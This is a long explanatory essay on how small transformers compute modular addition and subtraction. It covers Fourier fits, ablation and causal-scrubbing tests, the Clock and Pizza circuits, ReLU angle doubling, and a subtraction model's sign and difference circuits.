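Several peaks can also come from one repeating shape that isn't a sine. MIT's exercise sheet *More Discrete Fourier Transforms* notes that a triangle wave with two cycles can have power at 2 and at multiples of 2. In the addition model, twice 42 is 84, which is beyond the end of the spectrum, so it would appear at 113 − 84 = 29. Peaks at 42 and 29 may therefore come from a single repeating shape, which is worth ruling out before counting them as two independent waves.

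### How much a fit explains

The usual measure of a fit is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − Σ(x_n − x̂_n)² / Σ(x_n − x̄)²

Here x̂_n is the fitted value and x̄ is the mean of the row. A perfect fit scores 1, and a fit that always gives the mean scores 0. For the row 1, 0, 1, 4, 5, 4, 5, 8, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 50. The line accounts for 42 of that (84%) and the wave for 8 (16%).

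A high score can be misleading because the measure weights all variation equally, while the rest of the model may depend more on some of it. Suppose two neurons receive n + 1 + w/2 and n + 1 − w/2, where w is the wave 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, and the output is the first activation minus the second. Both inputs are positive for every token, so the ReLU changes nothing and the output is w.

A straight line explains 95% of the variance in each of the two neurons, but replacing both neurons with their lines makes the output 0 for every token. A fit that keeps only the mean and the wave explains 5% of each neuron's variance, yet it gives exactly the right output. This happens because the two neurons share the linear part, and the output weights cancel it.

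The same mismatch occurs in trained models. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the addition model's logits with a formula that explains 95% of their variance, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% had been making the model slightly worse.

An average over neurons can also hide weaker fits for individual neurons. In *2 digit subtraction*, the fits to the head-to-neuron weights explain about 97% of the variability overall but only about 90% for some irregular neurons.

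### Putting the formula into the model

A more direct test is to replace the real values with the fitted ones and measure the model's loss. Nanda and colleagues did this with 433 of the 512 neurons, replacing each one's activation with a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy didn't change. The test can also reveal a bad formula. *2 digit subtraction* replaced the neurons' activations with a fitted expression, and accuracy fell from 99.94% to 19.79%.

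If the model still works with the formula in place, the formula keeps enough of what is needed for the task on the inputs tested, but it may not describe the component accurately. In the two-neuron example, the formula that keeps only the wave passes this test perfectly but would badly mispredict either neuron's activation. I would want both the variance explained and the loss after replacement, because each can look good when the other is bad.

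### Removing a component

Ablation is a cruder test that shows only whether a component matters. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes three versions. Zero ablation sets the component's value to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over the data. Resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another randomly chosen input.

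For the row 1, 0, 1, 4, 5, 4, 5, 8, zero ablation causes an average squared error of 18.5, mean ablation 6.25, and resampling 12.5. Resampling always causes twice the average squared error of mean ablation, because it removes the right variation and also adds variation from the wrong input. Results from different methods therefore can't be compared as if they were on the same scale.

Another problem with zero-ablating the token terms alone is that the resulting error depends partly on an arbitrary choice. As the path expansion showed, we can move a constant from the position terms to the token terms without changing the model. If we move 10 into this row, the error from zero ablation rises from 18.5 to 188.5, while the other two errors stay the same.

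The choice of ablation matters a great deal for x_2, the vector at "=" in the addition model. Zero ablation ruins the model, but mean or resampling ablation would change nothing because the vector is the same for every sum. The choice matters less for the connection that carries the residual stream past the MLP, where Nanda and colleagues report a loss of 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ with mean ablation and 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ with zero ablation.

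Both losses are several times the original, but the increases are less than a millionth of the gap between the intact model's loss and the loss from random guessing. A percentage increase in loss therefore means little without the starting value.

Redwood Research prefers resampling because the other two methods can give the rest of the model a value it never normally receives. For example, a component might always output 1 or −1 and feed a ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5. The neuron's activation is then 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25 if the two cases are equally common. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with 0, which never normally occurs, and the neuron stays off. Resampling keeps the average activation at 0.25 and removes only its dependence on the current input.

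Researchers can also ablate everything except the part they think matters. Nanda and colleagues did both kinds of ablation with frequencies in the logits. Removing the key frequencies ruined performance, and removing all the others improved it. I think the second result is stronger evidence, because many parts of a model are necessary without being the whole explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing extends resampling to claims about what a component computes. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. If a part carries only one feature of the input under the hypothesis, the algorithm replaces that part's value with its value on a random input that has the same feature. If an input to a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the algorithm replaces it with its value on any random input. The algorithm makes all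 these replacements together, working back from the output, then measures the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay about the same.

In Redwood Research's example, one part is supposed to record only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its value on (5, 6, 7) should then be interchangeable with its value on (8, 0, 4). Under the hypothesis that the addition model's MLP output depends only on a + b modulo 113, the algorithm could replace the output for 100 + 20 with the output for 3 + 4, since both sums equal 7 modulo 113. Each answer has 113 such pairs, so there are many swaps to try.

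A wave in the token weights is harder to test this way, because the method allows a swap only if the two inputs agree exactly on the feature. If the feature is the sine and cosine of *a* at 42 cycles, no two of the 113 numbers have the same values, so no swap is allowed. Redwood Research described a generalised version that allows approximate matches, but had not settled how it should work.

An author explains in the comments that one way to avoid this is to split a component into the fitted formula and a remainder, then resample only the remainder to test the claim that it is unimportant. In the two-neuron example, the remainder after the line fit is w/2 in one neuron and −w/2 in the other. Resampling it scrambles the output, so the test correctly rejects the line.

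How much resampling scrambles the output depends on whether we take both remainders from the same random token or from different ones. With the same token, the output is always 1 or −1 and has the wrong sign half the time, so its average squared error is 2. With different tokens, the output is 0 half the time, and the average squared error falls to 1.5. Redwood Research warns that resampling correlated terms separately can make a hypothesis look better than it is. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

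A hypothesis is usually scored by the performance recovered, where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood Research's full hypothesis scored 72%, and less specific versions scored 84% and 88%. More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps, so a vague hypothesis can score higher than a detailed one that is closer to the truth.

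Nobody seems sure what counts as a good score. A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote that they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers, but would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. In a later review, an author still called the measure the most reasonable one available, but said that the poor scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. In the same discussion, a researcher who had tested the published explanation for modular arithmetic with their own version of causal scrubbing said that it had held up quite well, but didn't give a score.

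## How do periodic inputs let neurons add numbers on a circle?

A wave of frequency k over the number tokens gives each number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and cos(wa) and sin(wa) place it on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Since 113 steps make exactly k full turns, the sum automatically wraps around at 113. A model can score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

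However, a neuron above "=" doesn't receive a wave in a + b. With attention held fixed, it receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. The addition formula

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

needs products of the two, which have to come from the attention softmax or the ReLU. Much of the work since 2023 concerns how trained models divide the job between them.

### The circuit in the 2023 model

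Nanda and colleagues trained their model on 30% of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. The model's token embedding has six strong frequencies. Later parts of the model use five of them, which are its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The clearest evidence that the model adds angles comes from the output side. The neuron-logit map, W_U W_out, gives each neuron's effect on each of the 113 logits. As functions of the answer c, these effects consist almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of the five key frequencies. Removing these waves leaves a residual with less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Each wave corresponds to one weighted sum of the 512 neuron activations, which should be proportional to cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) if the model adds on circles. This formula explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten sums.

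Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a and b at a single key frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the activation. The polynomial includes these waves, their squares, and their products. The neurons' output weights match their input frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group affect the logits almost only through waves at frequency 14.

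The replacement and ablation tests gave these losses:

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 activations with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b from the polynomials | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP's activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

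Guessing evenly would give a loss of 4.7, so the model is worse than chance without the ten directions. The third row shows that keeping only the waves in a + b from the polynomials cuts the loss by 77%, so most of what these neurons compute is a by-product that slightly harms the answer.

Four more training runs with different random starting weights ended with different key frequencies, three or four in each run. One run used 40, 44 and 53. In all four runs, removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all other frequencies lowered it.

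### What a ReLU does with two waves

These results describe what goes into the neurons and what comes out. To see how a ReLU gets from one to the other, take a neuron whose token weights form the same wave for both numbers, as they do when attention is split evenly. Its pre-activation is

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = u cos θ, with u = 2cos(w(a−b)/2) and θ = w(a+b)/2 + φ

The angle θ already depends on the sum a + b, but it changes at half the rate we need. When k is odd, two pairs with the same sum modulo 113 can have values of θ that differ by half a turn. Doubling θ removes that ambiguity.

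The ReLU does the doubling. We can write ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2, and |cos θ| repeats twice per turn, so it contains only even multiples of θ:

|cos θ| = 2/π + (4/3π)cos 2θ − (4/15π)cos 4θ + …

Putting the two together gives

ReLU(u cos θ) = |u|/π + (u/2)cos θ + (2/3π)|u|cos 2θ − (2/15π)|u|cos 4θ + …

The third term is the useful one. Since 2θ = w(a+b) + 2φ, it equals (2/3π)|u|cos(w(a+b)+2φ), a wave in a + b.

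Over all pairs of numbers, the plain waves in a and b account for 74% of this ideal neuron's variance. A pure wave in a + b accounts for only 11%, and a wave in a − b accounts for another 11%. A degree-2 polynomial captures about 99% of the variance, even though the neuron never multiplies anything. The good polynomial fits in the 2023 model are therefore equally compatible with products made by attention and with a ReLU applied to a plain sum.

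### Why the output phase is twice the input phase

Suppose the neuron's effect on the logit for c is cos(wc+ψ). Multiplying this by the useful term gives

cos(w(a+b)+2φ)cos(wc+ψ) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)+2φ−ψ) + ½cos(w(a+b+c)+2φ+ψ)

The first part peaks at the right answer only if ψ = 2φ. Any other output phase ψ shifts the peak away from the right answer by a fixed amount.

When ψ = 2φ, the phase drops out of the first part, so every neuron at this frequency contributes the same useful wave, ½cos(w(a+b−c)). Everything else the neuron adds to the logits still depends on φ. The constant term |u|/π produces a wave whose phase shifts with 2φ, the plain waves produce terms whose phases shift with φ and 3φ, and the phase of the second part of the equation above shifts with 4φ. If the neurons' phases are evenly spread, these terms cancel when summed, while the useful waves add up.

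In principle, five neurons are enough. When N neurons have equally spaced phases, their terms in mφ cancel unless N divides m. Three neurons fail because the 3φ term remains, and four fail because the 4φ term remains. With five, the first remaining term is in 10φ, and no remaining term is larger than 5% of the useful wave.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which half of the ReLU matters. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention to add modulo 23, then swapped the activation function without retraining. With |z| or z² in place of the ReLU, the network still got every sum right. With z or z³, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance. These results fit the derivation, in which the z/2 half of the ReLU cancels across neurons and only functions with an even part can double the angle.

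### One sum worked through

Consider the example 100 + 20 = 7 modulo 113, at frequency 14. Since 14 × 100 is 44 more than a multiple of 113, the number 100 is 44/113 of a turn around the circle, at 140.2°. Likewise, 20 is at 172.0°. These angles give u = 1.92 and θ = 156.1° + φ. Five neurons with evenly spaced phases respond as follows.

| Input phase φ | Pre-activation | Activation | Output phase 2φ |
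|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.76 | 0 | 0° |
| 72° | −1.28 | 0 | 144° |
| 144° | 0.96 | 0.96 | 288° |
| 216° | 1.88 | 1.88 | 72° |
| 288° | 0.20 | 0.20 | 216° |

The three active neurons together give the logit for c a value of

0.96cos(wc+288°) + 1.88cos(wc+72°) + 0.20cos(wc+216°) = 1.04cos(wc − 313.6°)

The right answer, 7, is at 312.2°. The peak is 1.4° off because five neurons don't cancel everything, but neighbouring numbers on this circle are 3.2° apart, so 7 still gets the highest logit.

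The logit for 7 is 1.04245, only slightly higher than the 1.04227 for 112. The two numbers are neighbours on the frequency-14 circle because they are 8 apart modulo 113, and 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn of 113. Even a perfect cosine would separate their logits by only 0.15%.

Nanda and colleagues explain that using several frequencies solves this, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. At frequency 35, for example, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores −0.99. If all five key frequencies had equal strength and their neurons cancelled perfectly, each would contribute |cos(w(a−b)/2)|cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logit for c. For 100 + 20, the contributions to the logit for the correct answer, 7, would be 0.96, 0.77, 1.00, 0.67 and 0.83, which add up to 4.23. The logit for 112, which is off by 8, would fall to 1.33, and the strongest wrong answers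 would be 40 and 87, at 2.20.

### The unwanted factor

The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which equals |u|/2, measures how close together the two numbers lie on the circle, not their sum. If they lie on opposite sides, their waves cancel before they reach the neuron, so the ReLU receives almost no signal whose frequency it can double.

For example, 62 + 58 also equals 7 modulo 113. The two inputs differ by 4, and 14 × 4 = 56 is almost exactly half of 113, so they are nearly opposite on the circle at frequency 14. The five contributions to the correct logit are now 0.01, 0.73, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.88, which add up to 1.82. The best wrong answers, 20 and 107, each score 1.57, so the correct answer's lead has shrunk from 2.03 to 0.25.

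The factor also creates particular wrong answers. He and colleagues show this for a squared activation, where the factor becomes cos²(w(a−b)/2). Multiplying out,

cos²(w(a−b)/2)cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c))

Summing this over all frequencies gives a peak at a + b and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. With a ReLU, the false peaks are a third as high as the true peak. They explain why the strongest wrong answers in the worked example, 87 and 40, are twice 100 and twice 20. The softmax can still give nearly all the probability to the right answer if the logits are large enough.

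### Clock and Pizza

A transformer can use attention to avoid the factor. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention is constant, both trained on addition modulo 59. It calls the standard model's method the Clock and the other model's method the Pizza.

In the Clock, attention multiplies waves in a by waves in b, whereas in the Pizza it only averages the two points on the circle, and the MLP must compute the angle of their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. The ReLU derivation above is one way to find the slice, and Zhong and colleagues give another, based on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

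We can see from the heads of the 2023 model why multiplication helps. In two of them, the share on a is close to ½ + γ(cos(wa+η) − cos(wb+η)), where γ and η are constants. The varying part of this share multiplies the difference between what the head copies from a and from b. If the neuron reads that copied material as a wave with phase β, the product is

γ(cos(wa+η) − cos(wb+η))(cos(wa+β) − cos(wb+β)) = 2γ sin²(w(a−b)/2)(cos(η−β) − cos(w(a+b)+η+β))

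This contains a wave in a + b whose size is proportional to sin²(w(a−b)/2). The wave is largest when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where angle doubling fails. A model that uses both this wave and angle doubling can therefore get a fairly even signal for all pairs.

Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the two methods apart:

| Test | Constant attention (Pizza) | Standard attention (Clock) |
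|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the first three circles only | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradient with respect to a's embedding and its gradient with respect to b's. If the model uses only the sum of the two embeddings, a small change to either has the same effect, and the similarity is 1. In a product, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

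Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct logit depends on a − b. It is the average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means the difference accounts for most of the variation in the correct logit, as the factor |u| implies.

In the last test, they kept only a few of the embedding's circles. With one circle, the constant-attention model got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

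They also trained many models with attention somewhere between constant and fully learned. As the weight on learned attention increased, the models switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider models needed a higher weight to switch. Some runs fitted neither description and had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves. So Pizza and Clock are best treated as the two ends of a range.

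The 2023 model has standard attention and counts as a Clock, but Nanda and colleagues found heads that supply products only for frequencies 35 and 52. For 14, 41 and 42, the products presumably come from the ReLU. If the factor |u| were fully present, a pure wave in a + b could explain at most 81% of the variance in the weighted sums that feed the logits, but the measured figures for these three frequencies are 93% to 97%, so something must be evening out the signal. Neurons with different constant inputs could do this, but the 2023 analysis doesn't show whether they do.

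The MLP-only method also occurs inside larger circuits. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sums modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers assigned earlier in the sequence. Attention finds the right two numbers, and the last MLP receives the sum of what the attention head copies from them. Its pre-activations match a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. This part of the model, run alone on every pair of numbers, got 99.94% of the sums right.

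### The MLP as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues confirmed, mostly by running the MLP on every input, that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the MLP does this. They studied a model with constant attention and 512 neurons, again using addition modulo 59, and measured every neuron's input and output phase. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase (R² above 0.99), and at the frequency they examined most closely, the phases were spread around the whole circle.

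They then imagined infinitely many neurons, so that the sum over neurons becomes an integral over phases:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]cos(wc+2φ) dφ = (2/3)cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

This is the cancellation argument in continuous form. Every term in the expansion of the ReLU cancels except the one in 2θ, which contributes (2/3π) × ½. Integrating this over a range of 2π gives 2/3. A trained MLP approximates the integral with a finite number of rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the value of the function at the neuron's phase, and its width is the neuron's overall strength.

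The approximation is rougher than it would be with evenly spaced phases. The gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons around the circle, but the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049. If the phases were random, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean, so the spacing is nearly as irregular as random spacing. For a single neuron with a random phase, the unwanted terms at the correct answer are typically about three times as large as the useful term. With 116 random phases of equal strength, they would still be about 30% as large. Stronger neurons in sparse parts of the circle, which correspond to wider rectangles, can offset some of this error.

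Yip and colleagues tested their explanation by whether it could give a guarantee about the MLP with less computation than brute force, which requires running the MLP on every pair of numbers. Using the integral, they could bound the error from the phases and strengths alone, in time proportional to the number of parameters, and the bound was tight enough to be informative. Such a bound supports the explanation more strongly than a good fit does, because it holds for every input. They repeated the analysis on another 150 transformers.

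Zhong and colleagues had noticed that Pizza models often have a second circle at twice the frequency of the first. Numbers on opposite sides of the first circle sit close together on the second. For example, 62 and 58 are only one step apart on a second circle with frequency 28. Zhong and colleagues thought these extra circles were left over from earlier in training and mattered little at the end. Yip and colleagues argue instead that the doubled frequencies compensate for the pairs on which angle doubling fails, and that this explains why the logits of supposed Pizza models look more like those of a Clock than the formula predicts.

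### One algorithm or several?

Pizza and Clock models may be versions of the same algorithm if Pizza models repair their weak spot and Clock models use the ReLU for part of the computation. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that they are, and that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem.

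The Chinese remainder theorem implies that a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two share no factor other than 1. If a sum leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and 10 modulo 13, it must be 10 modulo 91. Each remainder leaves a set of equally spaced candidates, called a coset, and only one number from 0 to 90 is in both cosets.

A prime such as 113 can't be split this way, so the networks use a looser version. A neuron at frequency 14 responds most similarly to numbers 8 apart, such as 112, 7 and 15, because these are neighbours on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call a run of these neighbours an approximate coset, and prove that an ideal single-frequency ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer is active on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. Each frequency narrows down the candidates differently, and adding the logits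 singles out the number that fits them all.

The account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a model needs. For a modulus n and m frequencies chosen at random, the correct logit leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. A modulus of one million would need only twelve. The five runs of Nanda and colleagues used between three and five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs on a wide range of moduli and found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding instead use all the available frequencies. For instance, the modulo-23 network that He and colleagues studied used all eleven.

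The evidence for a common strategy is good, but Clock and Pizza still differ at a lower level. To compare neurons, McCracken and colleagues relabel the numbers so that every neuron has frequency 1 (a different relabelling does the same for modular multiplication). When they then hold b fixed and plot the pre-activation against a, neurons from all three kinds of model look alike. But with b fixed, a sum of two waves and a product of two waves both give a single wave in a, so we can't tell from this plot which part of the model made the products. The unified account explains why the frequencies work together, but we still need the earlier papers to explain how each neuron gets its signal.

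### How the circuit distorts the circle

The 2023 account describes the circuit as combining two rotations, as multiplying two complex numbers of length 1 does. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) used the public copy of the same model to check how far this comparison holds if the inputs can move off the circle.

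For each key frequency, they fed in only that frequency's part of the two number embeddings. They calculated how the matching cosine and sine readings from the MLP would respond to a tiny change in the first embedding, in any direction within the circle's plane. Complex multiplication would turn a small circle of these changes into another circle, but the trained model turns it into an ellipse. They report the distortion as |μ|, which is 0 for a circle and 1 for an ellipse squashed into a line. Values above 1 mean the map also reverses orientation, as a mirror does.

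| Frequency | Median distortion, by size of μ | Median length ÷ width of the ellipse | Share of points at or above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.347 | 2.06 | 1.3% |
| 35 | 0.390 | 2.27 | 8.9% |
| 41 | 0.304 | 1.87 | 5.8% |
| 42 | 0.446 | 2.61 | 21.5% |
| 52 | 0.400 | 2.28 | 4.1% |

The distortion is about as large as we would expect from the ReLU derivation. Ideal angle doubling moves a midpoint at distance r and angle α to distance r and angle 2α. It preserves the length of a small outward step and doubles that of a small sideways step, so the ellipse is twice as long as it is wide and |μ| is 1/3. All five medians are near 1/3, and none is near 0. Frequencies 14 and 41 are closest to 1/3, which fits their lack of a multiplying head, but frequency 42 also lacks one and is furthest from 1/3.

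Ideal doubling never reverses orientation, so it doesn't explain the last column. At frequency 14, the reversals occur only for pairs on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where the signal is weakest. At frequency 42, they cover a much larger area.

Training reduces the distortion. Its median over the five frequencies falls from 0.94 before training to 0.39 after. Twenty random planes through the trained model's embedding space have a typical value of 0.70, although three of them overlap with the key frequencies. In six separate training runs, 22 of 30 frequencies had medians between 0.30 and 0.45, but four were above 0.90.

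The distortion doesn't seem to matter for individual sums. Across 8,939 held-out pairs, its correlation with the correct logit's lead never exceeded 0.026 in magnitude. The test used a checkpoint from the middle of training, when the model got only 51% of those pairs right, so the result is weaker evidence about the finished model.

None of this overturns the 2023 account of how the model gets its answers. The copy that Fuentes and colleagues measured gets all 12,769 sums right, and the formula in a + b still fits its MLP readings on real tokens. But their results show that the formula holds only for those tokens. The circuit adds angles for points on the circle, but it doesn't multiply complex numbers in general, so the formula would poorly predict the results of an experiment that shrinks a number's embedding or pushes it towards the centre.

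## How do linear and periodic inputs combine in a subtraction model?

Waves suit modular addition because the numbers form a circle. In ordinary subtraction, 0 and 99 lie at opposite ends of a line, and a model also has to work out which number is larger. Evan Anders studied how a small transformer subtracts in two posts from December 2023. His one-layer model has four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons, and one token for each number from 0 to 99. It reads "a − b =" and outputs the sign of the difference, then its size, so 46 − 16 gives "+" and then "30".

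The model predicts the sign at "=". The sign then becomes the next input token, and the model predicts the difference at that position. Both predictions use the same token-to-neuron weights, but the current token and where the heads attend are different.

### The sign comes from straight lines

At "=", head 1 always attends to b and head 2 always attends to a. Head 0 puts about 0.6 of its attention on b and 0.1 on a, and head 3 does the reverse. For neurons that matter to the sign, the weights through each head are roughly a straight line over the numbers, and the heads that read b have the opposite slope to the heads that read a. If the slopes through heads 1 and 0 are m₁ and m₀, and we ignore the small shares, the pre-activation is

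z ≈ (m₁ + 0.6m₀)(b − a) + constant

Anders also fitted a line directly to the pre-activations. For neuron 17 he got z = −0.024(a − b) + 0.126, which gives these values:

| Problem | a − b | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 − 16 | 30 | −0.594 | 0 |
| 50 − 49 | 1 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 49 − 50 | −1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 16 − 46 | −30 | 0.846 | 0.846 |

The sign depends only on whether a − b is below zero, so the neurons don't need products of a and b. A ReLU applied to a linear function of a and b is already a soft version of that test.

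The neurons' effects on the "+" logit are nearly opposite to their effects on the "−" logit (the two lists of effects are at an angle of about 149°), so a neuron that raises one logit usually lowers the other. The model predicts "+" by default. The "+" logit stays at about 20 while a is larger than b, then falls linearly as b − a grows. The "−" logit starts near 0 and rises by about as much as the "+" logit falls.

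Anders tested this account on the sign prediction:

| Change | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 98.5% |
| Zero the 270 neurons with slopes above 0.001 in size | 3.79 | 12.7% |
| Zero the other 242 neurons | 0.069 | 98.53% |
| Replace every pre-activation with its fitted line | 0.080 | 97.93% |

The last row is the best evidence, because removing every wave from all 512 neurons causes only about 60 more errors in 10,000 problems. The 12.7% is harder to interpret. A model that always answered "+" would score 50.5%, so zeroing the 270 neurons must do more than hide which number is larger. It also removes whatever constant amount those neurons normally add to the logits.

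### Why plus is the default

When Anders set the token embeddings of a and b to zero, the "+" logit was 18.6 and the "−" logit 6.21, so the model always answered "+". This gap of 12.4 may exist because the neurons push towards "−" when they switch on, so a constant has to keep "+" ahead when they are off. That is more likely than Anders's explanation, that the "+" bias was a hedge because 5,050 of the 10,000 problems have a positive answer (counting 0 as positive). Hedging on those odds would separate the logits by only ln(5050/4950), or 0.02. The exact size of the gap depends on the arbitrary split between token and position embeddings.

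Anders summarises the circuit as two bent lines, one for the "+" logit and one for the "−" logit. Both logits are constant when a ≥ b. When a < b, the "+" logit falls by m(b − a) and the "−" logit rises by the same amount. This can't be exact near a = b. If the "+" logit is 20 higher at the bend, the "−" logit overtakes it only when 2m(b − a) > 20. Getting 49 − 50 right would therefore require m > 10, and the "+" logit would then fall by about 1,000 for 0 − 99.

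Neuron 17 suggests a possible solution. Its fitted line crosses zero at a − b = 5.25, so it is active even when a is five larger than b. If other neurons also become active while a is still larger, they can close most of the gap before b exceeds a. The logits still change gradually with a − b, so the sign is hardest to get right when a and b are close. The model gets about 150 signs wrong, and there are 99 problems in which b is larger by exactly one.

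### The error in the first post

The first post also reported that a straight line explained 68%, 97%, 89% and 53% of the variance in neuron 17's weights from heads 0, 1, 2 and 3, respectively. For neuron 22, a periodic neuron, a straight line explained less than 5% for every head.

In the second post, Anders says he has fixed a subtle bug in this calculation, but he doesn't describe the bug or give corrected percentages for the four heads. After the fix, he describes neuron 17's weights from heads 0 and 3 as basically linear with weak waves on top, whereas the first post showed strong waves in both. The figures of 68% and 53% are therefore probably too low. The bug shouldn't affect the ablations or the lines fitted to the pre-activations, because those come from running the model rather than multiplying its weight matrices.

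### The sign token selects the larger number

When the model predicts the difference, its current token is "+" or "−". The heads' queries therefore have only two possible values, and heads 0 and 3 switch places between them:

| Current token | Head 0 attends to | Head 3 attends to |
|---|---|---|
| + | b | a |
| − | a | b |

Head 3 always attends to the larger number, x, and head 0 to the smaller, y. The sign token already holds the result of comparing the two numbers, so the heads can do this without repeating the comparison. Heads 1 and 2 spread their attention roughly evenly and contribute little. When Anders removed them and gave heads 0 and 3 all-or-nothing attention, the loss over all 10,000 problems fell slightly, from 0.0181 to 0.0168.

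The neurons therefore get the same inputs from the two numbers in 33 − 10 as in 10 − 33, and the model only has to calculate x − y. The direct path adds one of two constants, depending on the sign. If we forced the wrong sign into the sequence, head 3 would read the smaller number, which doesn't happen in training with correct answers. The model would probably get the difference wrong too, though Anders didn't test this.

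### A line and three waves

After subtracting a fitted line from each neuron's weights through heads 0 and 3, Anders found peaks at 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 cycles per token, many of them with smaller peaks on either side. He fitted the weight for each number t with

mt + c + Σ_f [a_f cos(2πft + φ_f) + b_f cos(2πft + θ_f) cos(2πt/100 + η_f)]

where f runs over the three frequencies. The first two terms are the line, the a_f terms are the main peaks, and the b_f terms are the side peaks. This gives 17 parameters for 100 weights. A formula that flexible would explain about 16% of the variance of pure noise, so the 97% that it explains overall is not due to flexibility. Four neurons show the range of shapes:

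| Neuron | Weights over the numbers | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Almost a straight line, with weak waves | Over 99% |
| 5 | Waves at all three frequencies, by far the strongest at 0.39 | Over 99% |
| 125 | A zigzag that swells and shrinks, with power building up towards 0.48 | About 97% |
| 76 | One strong peak with power spread widely around it | About 90% |

Anders calls neuron 76 a mess. Its power falls off roughly as the inverse square of the distance from the peak. The power of a perfectly regular wave falls off in the same way if the wave completes a fractional number of cycles between 0 and 99, so the neuron may be less irregular than it looks.

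He then built every pre-activation from these fits and the all-or-nothing attention, keeping the constant inputs from the biases and the sign token. The loss rose from 0.0181 to 0.0341, and accuracy fell from 99.94% to 99.68%. Without the side peaks, the loss rose more than tenfold.

A much simpler formula, fitted to the pre-activations themselves, did better:

z = m(x − y) + c + A₁cos(2πfx + φ₁) + A₂cos(2πfy + φ₂)

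Each neuron now has one slope and one frequency. Anders fitted this only on problems with a from 50 to 99 and b from 0 to 49, a quarter of the total, and used the result for all the others. The loss was 0.0222 and the accuracy was 99.92%, with two more errors than the original model made.

Oddly, the simpler formula works well without side peaks, while the longer one needs them. This may be because the true frequencies aren't exactly 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48. Over 100 tokens, a wave of 33⅓ cycles drifts a third of a cycle away from a wave of 33 cycles, and the side-peak terms can correct some of that drift. If the second fit could adjust each frequency slightly, it wouldn't need the correction. The posts don't establish whether this is the reason.

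### How the line changes what the ReLU does with the waves

The line and the waves add until the ReLU makes them interact. As in modular addition, the ReLU partly converts the sum of a wave in x and a wave in y into their product, which contains a wave in x − y. The line affects how much of this product the ReLU produces.

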